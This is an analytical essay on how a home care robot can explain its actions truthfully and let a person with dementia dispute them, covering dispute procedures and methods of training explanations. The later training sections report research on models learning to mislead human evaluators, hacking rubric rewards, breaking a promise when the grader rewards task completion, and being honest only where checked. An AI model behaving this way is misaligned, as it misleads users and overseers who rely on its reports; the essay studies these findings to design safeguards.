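Carers and robots have other choices besides the full truth and a lie.

| Response | When she asks about her tablets | When a widow asks for her husband |
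|---|---|---|
| A false reason or fact | "I was tidying the table" | "He'll be home soon" |
| An omitted detail | "I thought you had taken them", without the news that her son changed the schedule | "He isn't here" |
| A change of subject | "Shall we put the kettle on?" | "What would you like for lunch?" |
| A response to the feeling | "You're worried about your tablets. Let's look in the box" | "You're missing him. Would you like to tell me about him?" |

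A robot should never give a false reason for its own action. A falsehood can bring quick relief, and for a person who can't retain the truth, relief may be all that any answer can achieve. That is a serious argument for lying in the widow's case, but it fails in Ms Hall's, because "I was tidying" leaves a wrong record in place and gives her no reason to check the box. The lie also hides mistakes made by the robot's maker and Ms Hall's son, so neither can fairly judge whether she needs it.

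Every short answer leaves something out, usually harmlessly. An omission misleads when the missing detail would change what the user does or whether she objects. Her son's change to the schedule is a borderline case. The robot can wait to mention it until she has looked in the box, but leaving it out to spare him an argument would protect him instead of her. "He isn't here" is true, but a widow could easily take it to mean that her husband will be back later.

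Changing the subject avoids saying anything false, and it can be kind when the matter is settled. If Ms Hall has had her tablets and is still worrying about them, a cup of tea may help more than a fourth explanation. But if the tablets might still be in the box, offering tea would distract her from a real need, much as the pharmacist's two minutes put off the patient who wanted help.

Responding to the feeling usually works better, because a question about a husband may be as much about loneliness as about his whereabouts. It also lets the robot be kind without saying anything false. But the robot may misjudge the feeling. If it says "You're worried" to someone who is angry, she will probably become angrier, and to a person who wants a fact, sympathy can sound like evasion. The robot should give Ms Hall both the fact and sympathy, since looking in the box addresses her worry as well as her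 question.

The hardest case is a widow who asks, "Is he dead?" Talking about her feelings would avoid the question. Her family and care staff should agree beforehand how the robot will respond, guided by any wishes she expressed while she could still decide. If they choose to tell her the truth, the robot can gently say that he has died and ring someone who can sit with her. If they want her to hear it only from a person, the robot can say that it will fetch her daughter to talk about him, but only if the daughter is coming.

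## How can the user dispute what the robot did?

Suppose the robot gives Ms Hall a kind, true answer about her tablets and she replies, "But I haven't had them." If the robot only repeats that the lid opened, its answer is still true but does little to help her.

### Information or a procedure?

Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. Revoking can include reviewing, correcting or rerunning the decision. Their definition uses a triggering standard, which requires enough evidence of a serious possible error to start a review. An overturn standard would require enough evidence to reverse the decision. The robot's answer "I didn't see you take any" would meet the triggering standard, and tablets still in the compartment would usually meet the overturn standard too.

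Huang and Grote contrast this with a broader account by Alfrink and colleagues, in which the people affected by an automated decision have an established procedure for dealing with the humans in control, who can step in. They prefer the narrow version, which leaves out the wider case for using the system at all, but they acknowledge that the information helps only if other things are in place, such as legal safeguards. Ms Hall needs the broader version because, unlike a bank's customer, she has no complaints department to go to, so she could have exactly the right information and nobody to give it to.

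According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), a fair procedure should give people an impartial reconsideration of an institution's decision about them by a set deadline, followed by an explanation and a remedy. Reviewers must be able to see the record, and the provider must not decide which cases they may hear.

The deadline matters most for medicine, where Ms Hall has perhaps an hour or two, depending on the medicine. A dispute can take far longer. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists one over an Arkansas home-care algorithm that affected people and public-interest groups pursued for seven years. The state eventually abandoned the system.

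Huang and Grote also expect the person affected to detect the error, with expert help if necessary. That is too much to ask of someone with dementia. A plain "no" from Ms Hall should be enough to trigger a check, because looking in a pill box takes little effort.

### A stuck switch

Suppose the switch on the lid has stuck, and nobody opened the box at 8.05. The robot tells Ms Hall, "Had the lid stayed shut, I would have left the box." This describes its rule correctly but wrongly implies that the lid opened. Someone with a good memory might reply that she never touched it, but Ms Hall is more likely to conclude that she opened the box and forgot.

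Huang and Grote describe a similar problem with a mortgage. A bank turns down Aisha because its records wrongly show that her debts are too high for her income. If the bank told her what debt-to-income ratio would have got her the loan, she could see that hers was already low enough. But many other changes might also have got her the loan, and the bank could tell her about one of those instead. It would be simpler to show Aisha her record and ask whether it is right.

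A decision-maker can also pick the explanation that suits it, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking. For example, a robot maker would probably rather talk about what Ms Hall did with the lid than about the quality of the switch.

As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask several "what if" questions of their own, with help from a case worker. Like the level 4 questions in IEEE 7001, these could expose the bad rule about the lid. They would not expose the stuck switch, however many the user asked, because they show only how the robot responds to a reading, not whether the reading is correct.

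In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue more generally that counterfactuals and other common explanations can show only that a system makes errors somewhere among similar cases, even when combined with a person's own sense of what is reasonable. That is a weak reason to reverse the decision in dispute. They identify three kinds of evidence that give stronger reasons.

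| Evidence | Example from banks and schools | Ms Hall's box |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong input | The bank's file includes court records about someone with the same name | The switch registered an opening while the lid was shut |
| Overruling evidence that the system never considered | A student accused of cheating produces her handwritten notes | The tablets are still in the compartment |
| Disagreement between equally good models | Some predict that the applicant will repay the loan and others that she won't | Some conclude that she took the dose and others that she didn't |

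The last row applies only if the robot uses a learned model, rather than a simple rule about the lid, to decide whether she has taken her dose. Suppose the maker could have chosen any of ten equally good models, and seven output "taken" while three output "not taken". Whichever answer the sensor readings support, at least three of the ten models are wrong. If the maker picked one at random, it had at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one.

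Overruling evidence is more useful to Ms Hall because she can use it without showing that anything malfunctioned. The switch and the rule may both have worked as the maker intended, but the robot never looked inside the box. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a system makes the best possible use of its information, giving it more information will not, on average, increase the number of wrong decisions. There is less excuse for ignoring this kind of evidence in a robot's decision than in a bank's, because a robot can check today whether a compartment is empty, while a bank has to wait to learn whether a borrower will repay in ten years.

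They leave open who should provide the evidence when the two sides have different interests. In Ms Hall's home, that should be the robot and the people responsible for it, since she can't test a switch.

### Who is right about the time?

People may also give up a sound objection because a robot contradicts them. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) showed this and analysed answers from 176 people recruited online, with a mean age of 41. Each watched a video, filmed from the user's point of view, in which the user comes home from a mindfulness class and asks a family health robot called Furhat to record it. The robot then says that it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 p.m.

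The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions. In two, the robot only repeated its information when the user questioned it. In the other two, it gave a detailed explanation from its records, which mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account. They also varied how sociable the robot was. The more sociable robot greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured as it spoke.

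Participants then imagined themselves as the user and chose when to take the medicine. Of the 166 who chose between the two times, 113 (68%) chose the robot's. Another ten people gave a different answer. The table shows what difference the explanation made.

| | Simple statement | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the user had misremembered or made a mistake | 50% | 22% |
| Thought the robot was at fault | 20% | 19% |
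| Thought someone else had changed the information | 5% | 35% |
| Followed the robot, among those who chose between the two times | 73% | 63% |

The explanation made people much less likely to blame the user. Fewer people also followed the robot, but this drop was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, or the study may have been too small to confirm a real effect. Sociability made no significant difference to the decision, and neither the explanation nor sociability affected how much people trusted the robot.

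Of the people who blamed the user, 87% followed the robot, compared with 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who thought someone else had changed the information. This doesn't prove that their suspicions affected whether they followed the robot, because people who already trusted robots may have been more likely both to blame the user and to follow one.

Wang and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that people tend to trust robots too much. The story only partly supports this, because participants couldn't find out which time was right, and a doctor might have changed the time. It is more worrying that about a third of those who suspected another person had interfered still chose the robot's time. In real life they could have phoned a pharmacist, but the questionnaire did not list that option.

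### People who already doubt their memory

Ms Hall may be more inclined to back down than a healthy 41-year-old. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (2025) describes research by Zhang and colleagues in which people who distrusted their own memories gave less weight to what they remembered. When they thought a memory might be wrong, they were also more likely to check it in easy but less reliable ways, such as asking someone else. The robot is the easiest source for Ms Hall to ask, and it would answer from the record she is disputing.

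Someone who defers on a point of fact may not be compliant in general. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (2025) reports earlier work in which people who distrusted their memories were prone to accept misinformation but scored much like others on compliance and suggestibility. Age may add to the problem. In *Age Differences in False Memories Induced by Misinformation* (2025), older adults reported more false memories than young adults after receiving misleading information.

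None of these studies tested how a person with dementia responds to a robot that is wrong about their tablets. Some people with dementia don't realise that their memory is failing, and they might argue with the robot more than Wang and colleagues' participants did. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which older adults trusted a robot much less after they saw it make an error with medication, however warm it seemed. But Ms Hall can't see the error in her record, so this finding may not apply to her.

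People may also get used to mistakes. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), ten younger adults lost some trust in a bathing robot when it began making errors, but their trust recovered while the errors continued. The nine older participants, whose median age was 83, were more likely to judge a feeding robot on things other than performance, such as cost and ethics.

A robot therefore shouldn't count Ms Hall's agreement as evidence that she took her tablets. If it says, "I thought you had taken them," and she answers, "Oh, then I must have," it should still look in the box.

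### From "no" to a corrected record

When Ms Hall objects, the robot should first stop, without asking her to justify herself. "No", "leave it" or a hand on the pill box should all count as objections, and she should have a large stop button for days when the robot can't understand her speech. The robot should stop only the action she objects to and anything that depends on it. If she objects to the robot taking her pill box, for example, it should leave her fall alarm on.

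It should then restore whatever it safely can, which usually means bringing the box back to where she can see it. It should not change the dose record from "taken" to "not taken" on her word alone, because it may then remind her to take a second dose. Instead, it should mark the dose as disputed and wait until someone has checked before reminding her to take it or treating it as taken.

The robot should record Ms Hall's objection in her own words, with the time, beside the original entry and without replacing it. Lee and Calvo note that users are often the first to notice that a sensor reading doesn't match their situation. They warn that a system that keeps repeating a wrong label can make people feel it is denying their experience, and that people who can't correct the label may learn to feel helpless. If Ms Hall objects three mornings in a row and the robot treats each objection as new,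 she may well stop objecting.

The robot needs to check the disputed reading against other evidence, because rereading the log would only produce "lid opened, 8.05" again. The robot and Ms Hall can look in the compartment together, then open and close the lid to see whether the switch responds. Even a full compartment can mislead them if her son has refilled the box since breakfast.

If the check doesn't settle the matter, the robot has to contact a person. It should give Ms Hall that person's name, not just refer her to "support", and the person must be able to see the log and change the outcome. If her son's new schedule may have caused the mistake, someone other than him should review it, and only a pharmacist, nurse or doctor should advise her on a late dose. There must also be a second person to ring if the first doesn't answer.

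A phone call is probably a better way to alert a carer than a silent notification. Six of the carers Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed wanted direct and timely notice when someone needed to step in, and one relative preferred a call because it suggested urgency. But seven participants warned that carers abandon systems that make more work for them, so a minor dispute, such as one about where the robot left a cushion, can wait for the next visit.

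Finally, someone has to tell Ms Hall the result, even if she has forgotten she objected. The robot could give her the finding and the remedy by saying, "Your tablets were still in the box. I was wrong. Priya, the pharmacist, says you can take them now." It should also correct any message it sent to her son saying she had taken the tablets.

Sometimes the robot's record will be right. Five of the professionals whom Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed warned that correcting people with dementia can upset them, although one carer thought a correction might be easier to accept from a computer. The robot can say once that the compartment is empty and that Priya will ring about it, but it doesn't need to persuade the user.

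Repeated disputes call for more than correcting each entry. Five wrong entries in a month suggest that the household should stop using lid openings to record doses. The maker should also be told, because other homes may have the same switch.

### When she refuses

Ms Hall may understand the explanation and still not want the robot to touch her tablets. Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, argues that carers should normally accept a "no". The person may not have understood the question, may have disliked being talked to like a child, or may have a rational objection.

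Nordgren allows some pressure when care is essential to survival, health or hygiene, cannot be delayed any longer and has no alternative. Carers and close relatives should first agree that pressure is in the person's best interests, taking account of what the person wants now and wanted before dementia. The possible methods range from clearer information, through rewards and appeals to a doctor's authority, to deception and coercion. Nordgren would limit pressure more strictly for assistive technology, because most of it is useful but not necessary. For robots, Nordgren rejects deception and coercion, since more help from people would be a better alternative.

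That argument dates from when care robots were mostly a future prospect. It would be weaker in a home where the robot is the only help available at eight in the morning. Even so, refusing the robot is different from refusing the medicine. If Ms Hall tells the robot to go away, it should leave the box and ask someone to visit or ring her, because she may accept the same tablets from a neighbour.

Rephrasing a question as "You have always liked to do this, haven't you?" also looks risky for a robot, even though Nordgren lists it among the methods that respect a person's autonomy. Someone who doubts her memory may accept the robot's version of her past.

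### When her son disagrees

Ms Hall wants the box on the table, but her son wants the robot to put it away. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, a 2024 position paper, proposes that machines should be able to explain their reasoning in a dialogue and assess people's reasons for objecting. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), Civit, Andriella and colleagues developed a method of this kind for disagreements between a carer and the person receiving care.

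Each option and each reason starts with a score between 0 and 1. Reasons can support or attack an option. To find an option's final strength, the robot adds up the reasons for it and subtracts the reasons against it, which gives E. If the option starts at b, its strength is:

b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²) when E is positive

b − b × E² / (1 + E²) when E is zero or negative

In the main example, a robot tests an older patient for frailty. The carer gives two reasons to repeat any test that goes wrong, and the patient gives one reason not to, lack of time. Each reason and each option starts with a strength of 0.5. For repeating the test, E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises its strength to 0.6. The strength of not repeating it falls to 0.4, so the robot sides with the carer. When the patient then loses their balance, the robot adds the risk of a fall as a new reason, and not repeating the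 test moves ahead, 0.505 to 0.495.

With this method, anyone can inspect the reasons, and a new observation can change the result without retraining the robot. But it would be unfair to Ms Hall, because a person who finds it hard to put reasons into words will tend to lose to someone who can list several. Suppose her son gives two reasons for putting the box away, that she once took a double dose and that he can't visit in the mornings. She gives one reason for leaving it out, that she likes to see her tablets. He wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Even if the robot raises her reason to the maximum score of 1, E becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and she only ties.

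Civit and colleagues warn that giving more weight to a carer's arguments about health might improve some decisions, but could also introduce another bias by putting the carer's preferences ahead of the other person's autonomy. They haven't tested the method in real use, and it doesn't yet generate an explanation of its choice.

A robot could still use it to set out a disagreement clearly for a family or a nurse. But the robot should not use the totals to decide whose wishes count, because her son's longer list doesn't override a choice she has the capacity to make.

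### Who changed the setting?

The robot may not need to mention the son's schedule change in its first sentence, but once Ms Hall disputes the action, it should tell her about any change that contributed to it. In Wang and colleagues' study, only 5% of participants suspected another person when the robot gave no details. Without those details, Ms Hall may blame her memory for something her son did.

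The robot must not claim more than the log records. If several relatives share an account, it can say, "Someone changed the time yesterday, using the family account." Participants in the study thought of partners who had edited the wrong reminder and children who had played with the settings. If the robot guesses that it was the son, the user could end up quarrelling with the wrong person.

Some changes will be malicious. Wang and colleagues note that an abuser could use a robot to control or harm someone in the household, and that a small change to health information could lead to the wrong medication. They add that a factory's strict access controls would be impractical in a home. A reasonable compromise is to let relatives change harmless settings freely, but require separate accounts for medicine and tell Ms Hall about each change when it happens. Nobody should be able to remove her stop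 button, delete her objections or make themselves the only person the robot will ring.

### What the relatives hear

Telling relatives about a dispute can protect Ms Hall, but it also exposes her private life. Nordgren gives the example of an alarm that alerts relatives when someone with dementia leaves a set area. The alarm may help them find the person if she is lost, but they also learn when she has gone to the pub. A log of disputes could be just as revealing, since it might show that Ms Hall was confused on Tuesday and swore at the robot on Wednesday.

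Families also worry about how devices handle data. In the focus groups described in *Adopting assistive technologies for the support and care of people* (2026), a relative asked, "Where does the data go to?" Participants wanted clear information about this, and saw trust and a sense of control as crucial.

The robot can limit what it tells each person to what they need for their task. Her son may need to hear only "Your mother's morning dose is in doubt. Can you ring her?" The pharmacist needs the name of the medicine, the time it was due and what was in the compartment. A reviewer investigating the mistake needs that morning's full log, but not last month's video of her kitchen.

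Ms Hall should choose in advance whom the robot contacts, and it should tell her before it rings anyone. If every objection were automatically reported to her son, she would lose some privacy each time she disputed the robot, and she might decide to keep quiet. If looking in the box settles a dispute, the robot usually doesn't need to report it.

### When the robot should not give way at once

Suppose the compartment is empty, but Ms Hall insists that she hasn't had her tablets and wants tomorrow's. If a double dose could seriously harm her, the robot may keep the box closed while it rings the pharmacist. It may refuse only when doing what she asks would cause serious and immediate danger. Inconvenience to her son or the care home is not enough, nor is a general worry that she makes poor choices.

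If the robot withholds medication, it must also use the mildest measure that will work. It could give her today's empty compartment to inspect and keep only the remaining doses out of reach. It should not pull the box from her hands, because a struggle could injure her. If she already has the tablets, it can warn her and call for help.

While it refuses, the robot owes her more than if it had given way. It has to tell her that it is keeping the box closed, in words such as "I'm keeping this shut because a second dose could hurt you. I'm ringing Priya now." Pretending the lid has jammed would take away her chance to object. The robot should stay with her, keep the box in sight and record when the refusal began.

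The refusal also needs a time limit. If Priya doesn't answer within a few minutes, the robot should ring the next person, and then an urgent medical line. The pharmacist's instructions for each medicine should cover what happens if nobody answers. Afterwards, someone other than the person who set the rule should check whether the refusal was justified. If it wasn't, the people responsible should apologise to Ms Hall, and the robot should not refuse her for the same reason the next day.

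## How can a robot be trained to give such answers?

A robot that takes Ms Hall's pill box away, or refuses to open it, has a few seconds to explain why. Engineers cannot write an explanation in advance for every situation, so the robot needs a way to produce one. The simplest method is to fill in a fixed sentence from the event log. The most ambitious is to train a language model on thousands of questions and reward its better answers. Researchers have mainly tried the simpler methods on care robots.

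| Method | How far it has got on care robots |
|---|---|
| Templates filled from the event log | Built into a robot for retirement homes, as a first step towards rewording |
| A logged cause that a language model rewords | Built into the same robot, but university staff judged the answers, not residents |
| Fine-tuning on answers written with users, care partners and clinicians | A proposal |
| Reinforcement learning with a score for each answer | A proposal, with evidence from chatbots and a driving model |
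| Simulated listeners with dementia | One robot-dog project has simulated patients, but not to train answers |
| Adapting answers to what one person remembers | Tried on invented conversations with a hospital robot |

### Sentences with gaps

A template for Ms Hall's question might read: "I thought you had taken your [item], so I [action]. [Sensor reading], but [what I didn't observe]. Shall we [check]?" The robot fills each gap from a field in the log. With five items, four actions, three sensor readings and three kinds of missing evidence, the template can produce only 180 answers, all of which a tester could read in an afternoon.

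The template also needs rules for empty fields. If the camera was off, "I didn't see you take any" would suggest that the robot had been watching, so the robot should say that the camera was off instead. If the log contains no cause, the robot should admit that it can't tell her why.

Someone has to choose which facts a robot's explanation includes. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* that explanations drawn straight from a robot's formal records are mostly truthful but wordy and hard to read. In their laboratory version of a factory task, the most detailed explanations averaged nearly 1,800 words.

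Templates can also become dull. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025) reports that users of a robot in a Málaga retirement home remarked on its monotonous language. Ms Hall might not notice the repetition, but her son would. More seriously, a template works only if the robot recognises the question. The robot has to match "Where have my pills got to?" to the same log entry as "Why did you take my tablets away?"

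### Rewording the cause for the person asking

The Málaga researchers and colleagues in Umeå, Sweden, built a system that addresses both problems. Whenever the robot's program changes what the robot is doing, it adds a line to a causal log with the time, the new event and the conditions that triggered it. When someone asks a question, a trained classifier matches it to a type of event and predicts whether the speaker is a resident, a relative or a technician. Half the questions used to train the classifier came from people at a retirement home, and the other half were variations written by ChatGPT.

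The software then finds the latest matching event, looks up plain descriptions of the event and its causes in a handwritten dictionary, and joins them with "because" and "as a result". Finally, Llama 3.1 8B, a language model small enough to run on the premises, shortens the text to suit the person and the question.

To test the last step, the researchers gave the model the cause alone, the cause with the question, the cause with the speaker's role, or all three. Thirty people, mostly staff of a university electronics department, picked their favourite of the four answers to each of 12 questions. They chose the answer based on all three 72% of the time. Part of its advantage was that it addressed the right person, whereas without the question, the model sometimes greeted Alberto when his child was asking about him.

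The raters only imagined being residents or relatives, and an answer they preferred can still be false. When a relative asked why the robot was moving around their father's room, the log showed that it had finished a request and was looking for something else to do. Of the 30 raters, 26 preferred an answer in which the robot added that it might remind him of his medication schedule, although the log didn't mention medication. In another answer, which 14 people preferred, the robot told a resident it was glad to see them doing well, although it had no information about their health.

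Some errors came from the dictionary. Its entry for the lunch menu used one phrase for two situations: Alberto had no therapy scheduled, or he had just completed it. One reworded answer said he was not in therapy that day, and another said he had finished it. If Ms Hall's dictionary described an event as "dose taken or box opened", the model could likewise pick "taken".

The classifier also guessed the speaker's role wrong for 14 of 90 new questions. If a neighbour phrased a question the way a daughter would, the robot could therefore tell them what it tells relatives. The researchers suggest electronic badges as a safeguard.

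### Why rewording adds false detail

A language model writes what usually follows in similar text, so it may give a common reason instead of the one in the log. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often this happens with decisions about credit, jobs and education. They gave five language models a record of which facts had counted for and against a person, and asked for an explanation in plain language. The best model correctly described whether the main facts had counted for or against the person 98.6% of the time. The two smallest models did so 71% and 76% of the time.

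Most of these errors were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods, which sound reasonable but contradict the record. In one set of cases, having one to five years' work experience had counted in the employee's favour. A small model's explanations described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because of an assumption that long experience is a strength. When nothing in the record seemed to justify a bad result, some models made up a reason, such as telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

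A model could easily make both mistakes with Ms Hall's log. People usually open a pill box to take pills, so the model may turn "the lid opened" into "you took your tablets". If the log records that the box moved but not why, the model may also invent a kind motive.

Personal details in a prompt can make a model more likely to give a false reason. Van den Bulck and colleagues told models that a student's health had played no part in a decision. When the prompt also labelled the student's health as bad, one small model still mentioned it in 44% of explanations, compared with 2% without the label. A model told that Ms Hall has dementia might blame her memory when the real cause was a faulty sensor. It would be safer to leave the diagnosis out of the prompt and tell the model to put one idea in each sentence.

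Careful instructions are not enough. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small model an applicant's details and the four main causes of the credit decision, among other information, and told it to avoid jargon and figures. In the case they audited, the model reversed three of the four causes. Although this is only one case, their proposal to check the text after the model writes it is sensible.

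Van den Bulck and colleagues had a language model from a different company list the claims in each explanation without seeing the record, then compared that list with the facts. The list was entirely correct for 94 of the 100 explanations they inspected by hand. A home robot could run the same check before it speaks and fall back on the template if the log doesn't support a claim.

Counting shared words would not catch the problem. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, who also had a language model shorten their robot's explanations, reported word-overlap scores of 0.71 to 0.87 out of 1. But "You took the tablets because the lid opened" and "The lid opened because you took the tablets" would match perfectly on such a measure, since they contain the same words. The organisers of a 2026 competition on simplifying medical summaries take a more direct approach, asking entrants to find unsupported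 additions. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) lists these as one of five error types.

### Examples to imitate

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on chosen examples, which makes similar answers more likely. For a care robot, each example would contain a log, a question and a good answer. People with memory problems can show which wording they understand, and care partners know whether the household says "tablets" or "pills". A pharmacist can decide what the robot should say about a late dose. An engineer has to check that the log supports every clause, because the others cannot.

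For Ms Hall's question, the target answer is:

"I thought you had taken your tablets, so I put the box away. The lid opened, but I didn't see you take any. Shall we look in the box?"

A flawed answer to the same question might be:

"As I told you, dear, I was worried about you, so I tidied your tablets away. You've definitely had them, because you opened the box. Your son and I have it all in hand, so how about a nice cup of tea?"

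| Words in the flawed answer | Fault |
|---|---|
| "As I told you" | Reminds her that she forgets, and tells her nothing else |
| "dear" | Patronising |
| "I was worried about you" | Claims a feeling the robot doesn't have |
| "I tidied your tablets away" | False reason: the robot acted on the dose record |
| "You've definitely had them" | Overconfident: nobody saw her take them |
| "because you opened the box" | Weak inference: the sensor registers the lid, not who opened it or what they took |
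| "Your son and I have it all in hand" | Uses her son's authority to discourage an objection |
| "how about a nice cup of tea?" | Distracts her from checking, and offers no way to dispute the action |

Some training methods use both answers, making the model more likely to give the target answer and less likely to give the flawed one. But the flawed answer has eight faults, and comparing the two doesn't show which of them matter, so the model might learn only to avoid saying "dear" and mentioning tea. The writers should therefore also produce versions with a single fault, such as the target answer with "I was tidying" in place of the true reason.

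The training examples should also pair the same question with different answers when the logs differ. Otherwise the model may learn to say "I thought you had taken your tablets" whenever anyone asks about a pill box.

| What the log shows | How the target answer begins |
|---|---|
| A remote operator moved the box | "Someone at the company was steering me, and they put your box away." |
| Her son had told the robot to clear the box away at 8.30 | "Your son asked me to put the box away at half past eight." |
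| A neural network moved the box, with no recorded reason | "I put your box away, but I can't tell you why." |

The closest work to this on a care robot is about reminiscence. In *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture*, Zhao, Lopez and colleagues (2026) had relatives and carers enter life stories and photographs through a website. A robot used this material in conversations with people with dementia, and the researchers want to use the recorded sessions to fine-tune later models. The project shows that relatives and carers can supply material for a robot's conversations. Explaining the robot's own actions is harder for them because they don't know what is in its log.

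### Scoring each answer

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers don't have to write a target answer for every question, but the model learns whatever earns a high score, including things they never meant to encourage.

Suppose the grader gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 for faithfulness (F), comprehension (C), calibration (K) and offering a way to object (O). The maker adds pleasantness (P), because customers like a pleasant robot. The simplest reward gives all five equal weight:

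R = 0.2F + 0.2C + 0.2K + 0.2O + 0.2P

Take three possible answers. One is the target. The charming one is "I was tidying, to keep your table nice for you. I'm not sure you've had your tablets. Shall I bring the box back?" The third simply reads out the log: "Dose status set to taken following lid event, 08:05." With invented scores, the results are:

| Answer | F | C | K | O | P | Weighted sum | With minimum standards |
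|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Charming | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Log entry | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, the charming answer scores highest although its reason is false. If the maker raised the weight on faithfulness to 0.6 and cut each of the others to 0.1, the target answer would score highest, but the log entry, which Ms Hall couldn't follow, would score 0.67.

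Minimum standards avoid this trade. In the last column, an answer scores zero unless F is at least 0.9 and C, K and O are each at least 0.6. An answer that passes keeps its weighted sum, so pleasantness can still decide between two adequate answers, but it can't make up for a lie.

Training a model by adding up its points on a checklist can be dangerous. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small language model trained this way on checklists for medical advice. Its checklist score on a separate test rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by doctors and kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote answers four times as long and buried the important advice. Told "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

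The researchers could see the cause before any training. When they edited answers to 300 medical cases, naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. They grouped the items so that a group counted only if every item in it was met, and added conditions that void a group. These changes brought the doctors' score back up to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's, perhaps because the groups' points were still added together. A version fine-tuned on example answers, without reinforcement learning, scored higher than the untrained model on the doctors' criteria but lost 5.7 points on a medical exam.

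Other researchers have built stricter rules. *CARE* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer breaks any hard constraint. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives zero if an answer fails one essential criterion, only partly meets two, or runs over a set length. Its full method beat training on correct final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 tests of questions about images. The method included several other changes, so the gain can't all be credited to this rule.

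If an answer must meet all four standards to earn any reward, a model early in training may have nothing to learn from. Suppose it meets each standard half the time, independently. Only one answer in 16 then meets all four, and in a group of eight answers, the size that Yu and colleagues used, there is a 60% chance that none does. Every answer in that group scores zero, so the scores don't show which was closest. If fine-tuning first raises the pass rate on each standard to 90%, about two-thirds of answers meet all four. It therefore makes sense to fine-tune before using rewards.

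The grader also needs a sound way to score faithfulness. It could use the consistency critic that Foutter and colleagues used to train a driving model, though an invented account can also be consistent. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead judges an explanation by whether it helps other models predict what the system will do. If the robot gives the dose record as its reason, a reader should predict that it will leave the box alone when the record shows "not taken", and a simulator can test that prediction. By this test, explanations were highly misleading in about 15% of cases for small models and about 7% for leading models.

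### When pleasing the grader pays

Even a well-built reward depends on who or what gives the scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that are small by current standards. After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate.

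The evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes. Given three minutes for each question about a long text, they accepted 41% of the models' wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. On programming tasks, the share they accepted rose by 18 points. The models had learned to choose evidence selectively or make it up, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

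These evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, and they earned more for correct judgements. Ms Hall is less likely to catch a persuasive mistake in the robot's account of her morning. If the robot learned from her approval, it could become better at convincing her without becoming more truthful. Anyone who scores its answers for truth should see the log, the tested cause and the contents of the box.

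The problem remains when software replaces people as graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained model won when strong graders used a checklist, but lost when graders of the same class compared whole answers without one. The checklist rewarded completeness more than it penalized rambling or drifting from the facts.

Recent evidence suggests that a model can also learn to seek its grader's approval. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that follows its developers' intentions, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what the model believed. Using versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, they fine-tuned one copy on invented documents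 in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the company's leaders preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it expected the grader to reward.

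These were intermediate versions of a model working on code, so the percentages don't apply to a home robot. But a robot could also pass every test of faithfulness by being truthful only where it expects a check. It might answer honestly about tablets, which its maker tests often, and invent a reason for a broken vase. Makers should therefore keep checking the robot's answers against the log in Ms Hall's home after training ends.

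### Practising on simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning needs far more answers than people with dementia could judge. The medical study used 64 questions at each of 300 steps and eight answers to each question, a total of 153,600 answers. A simulated listener, a language model that plays someone with memory loss, could respond to all of them.

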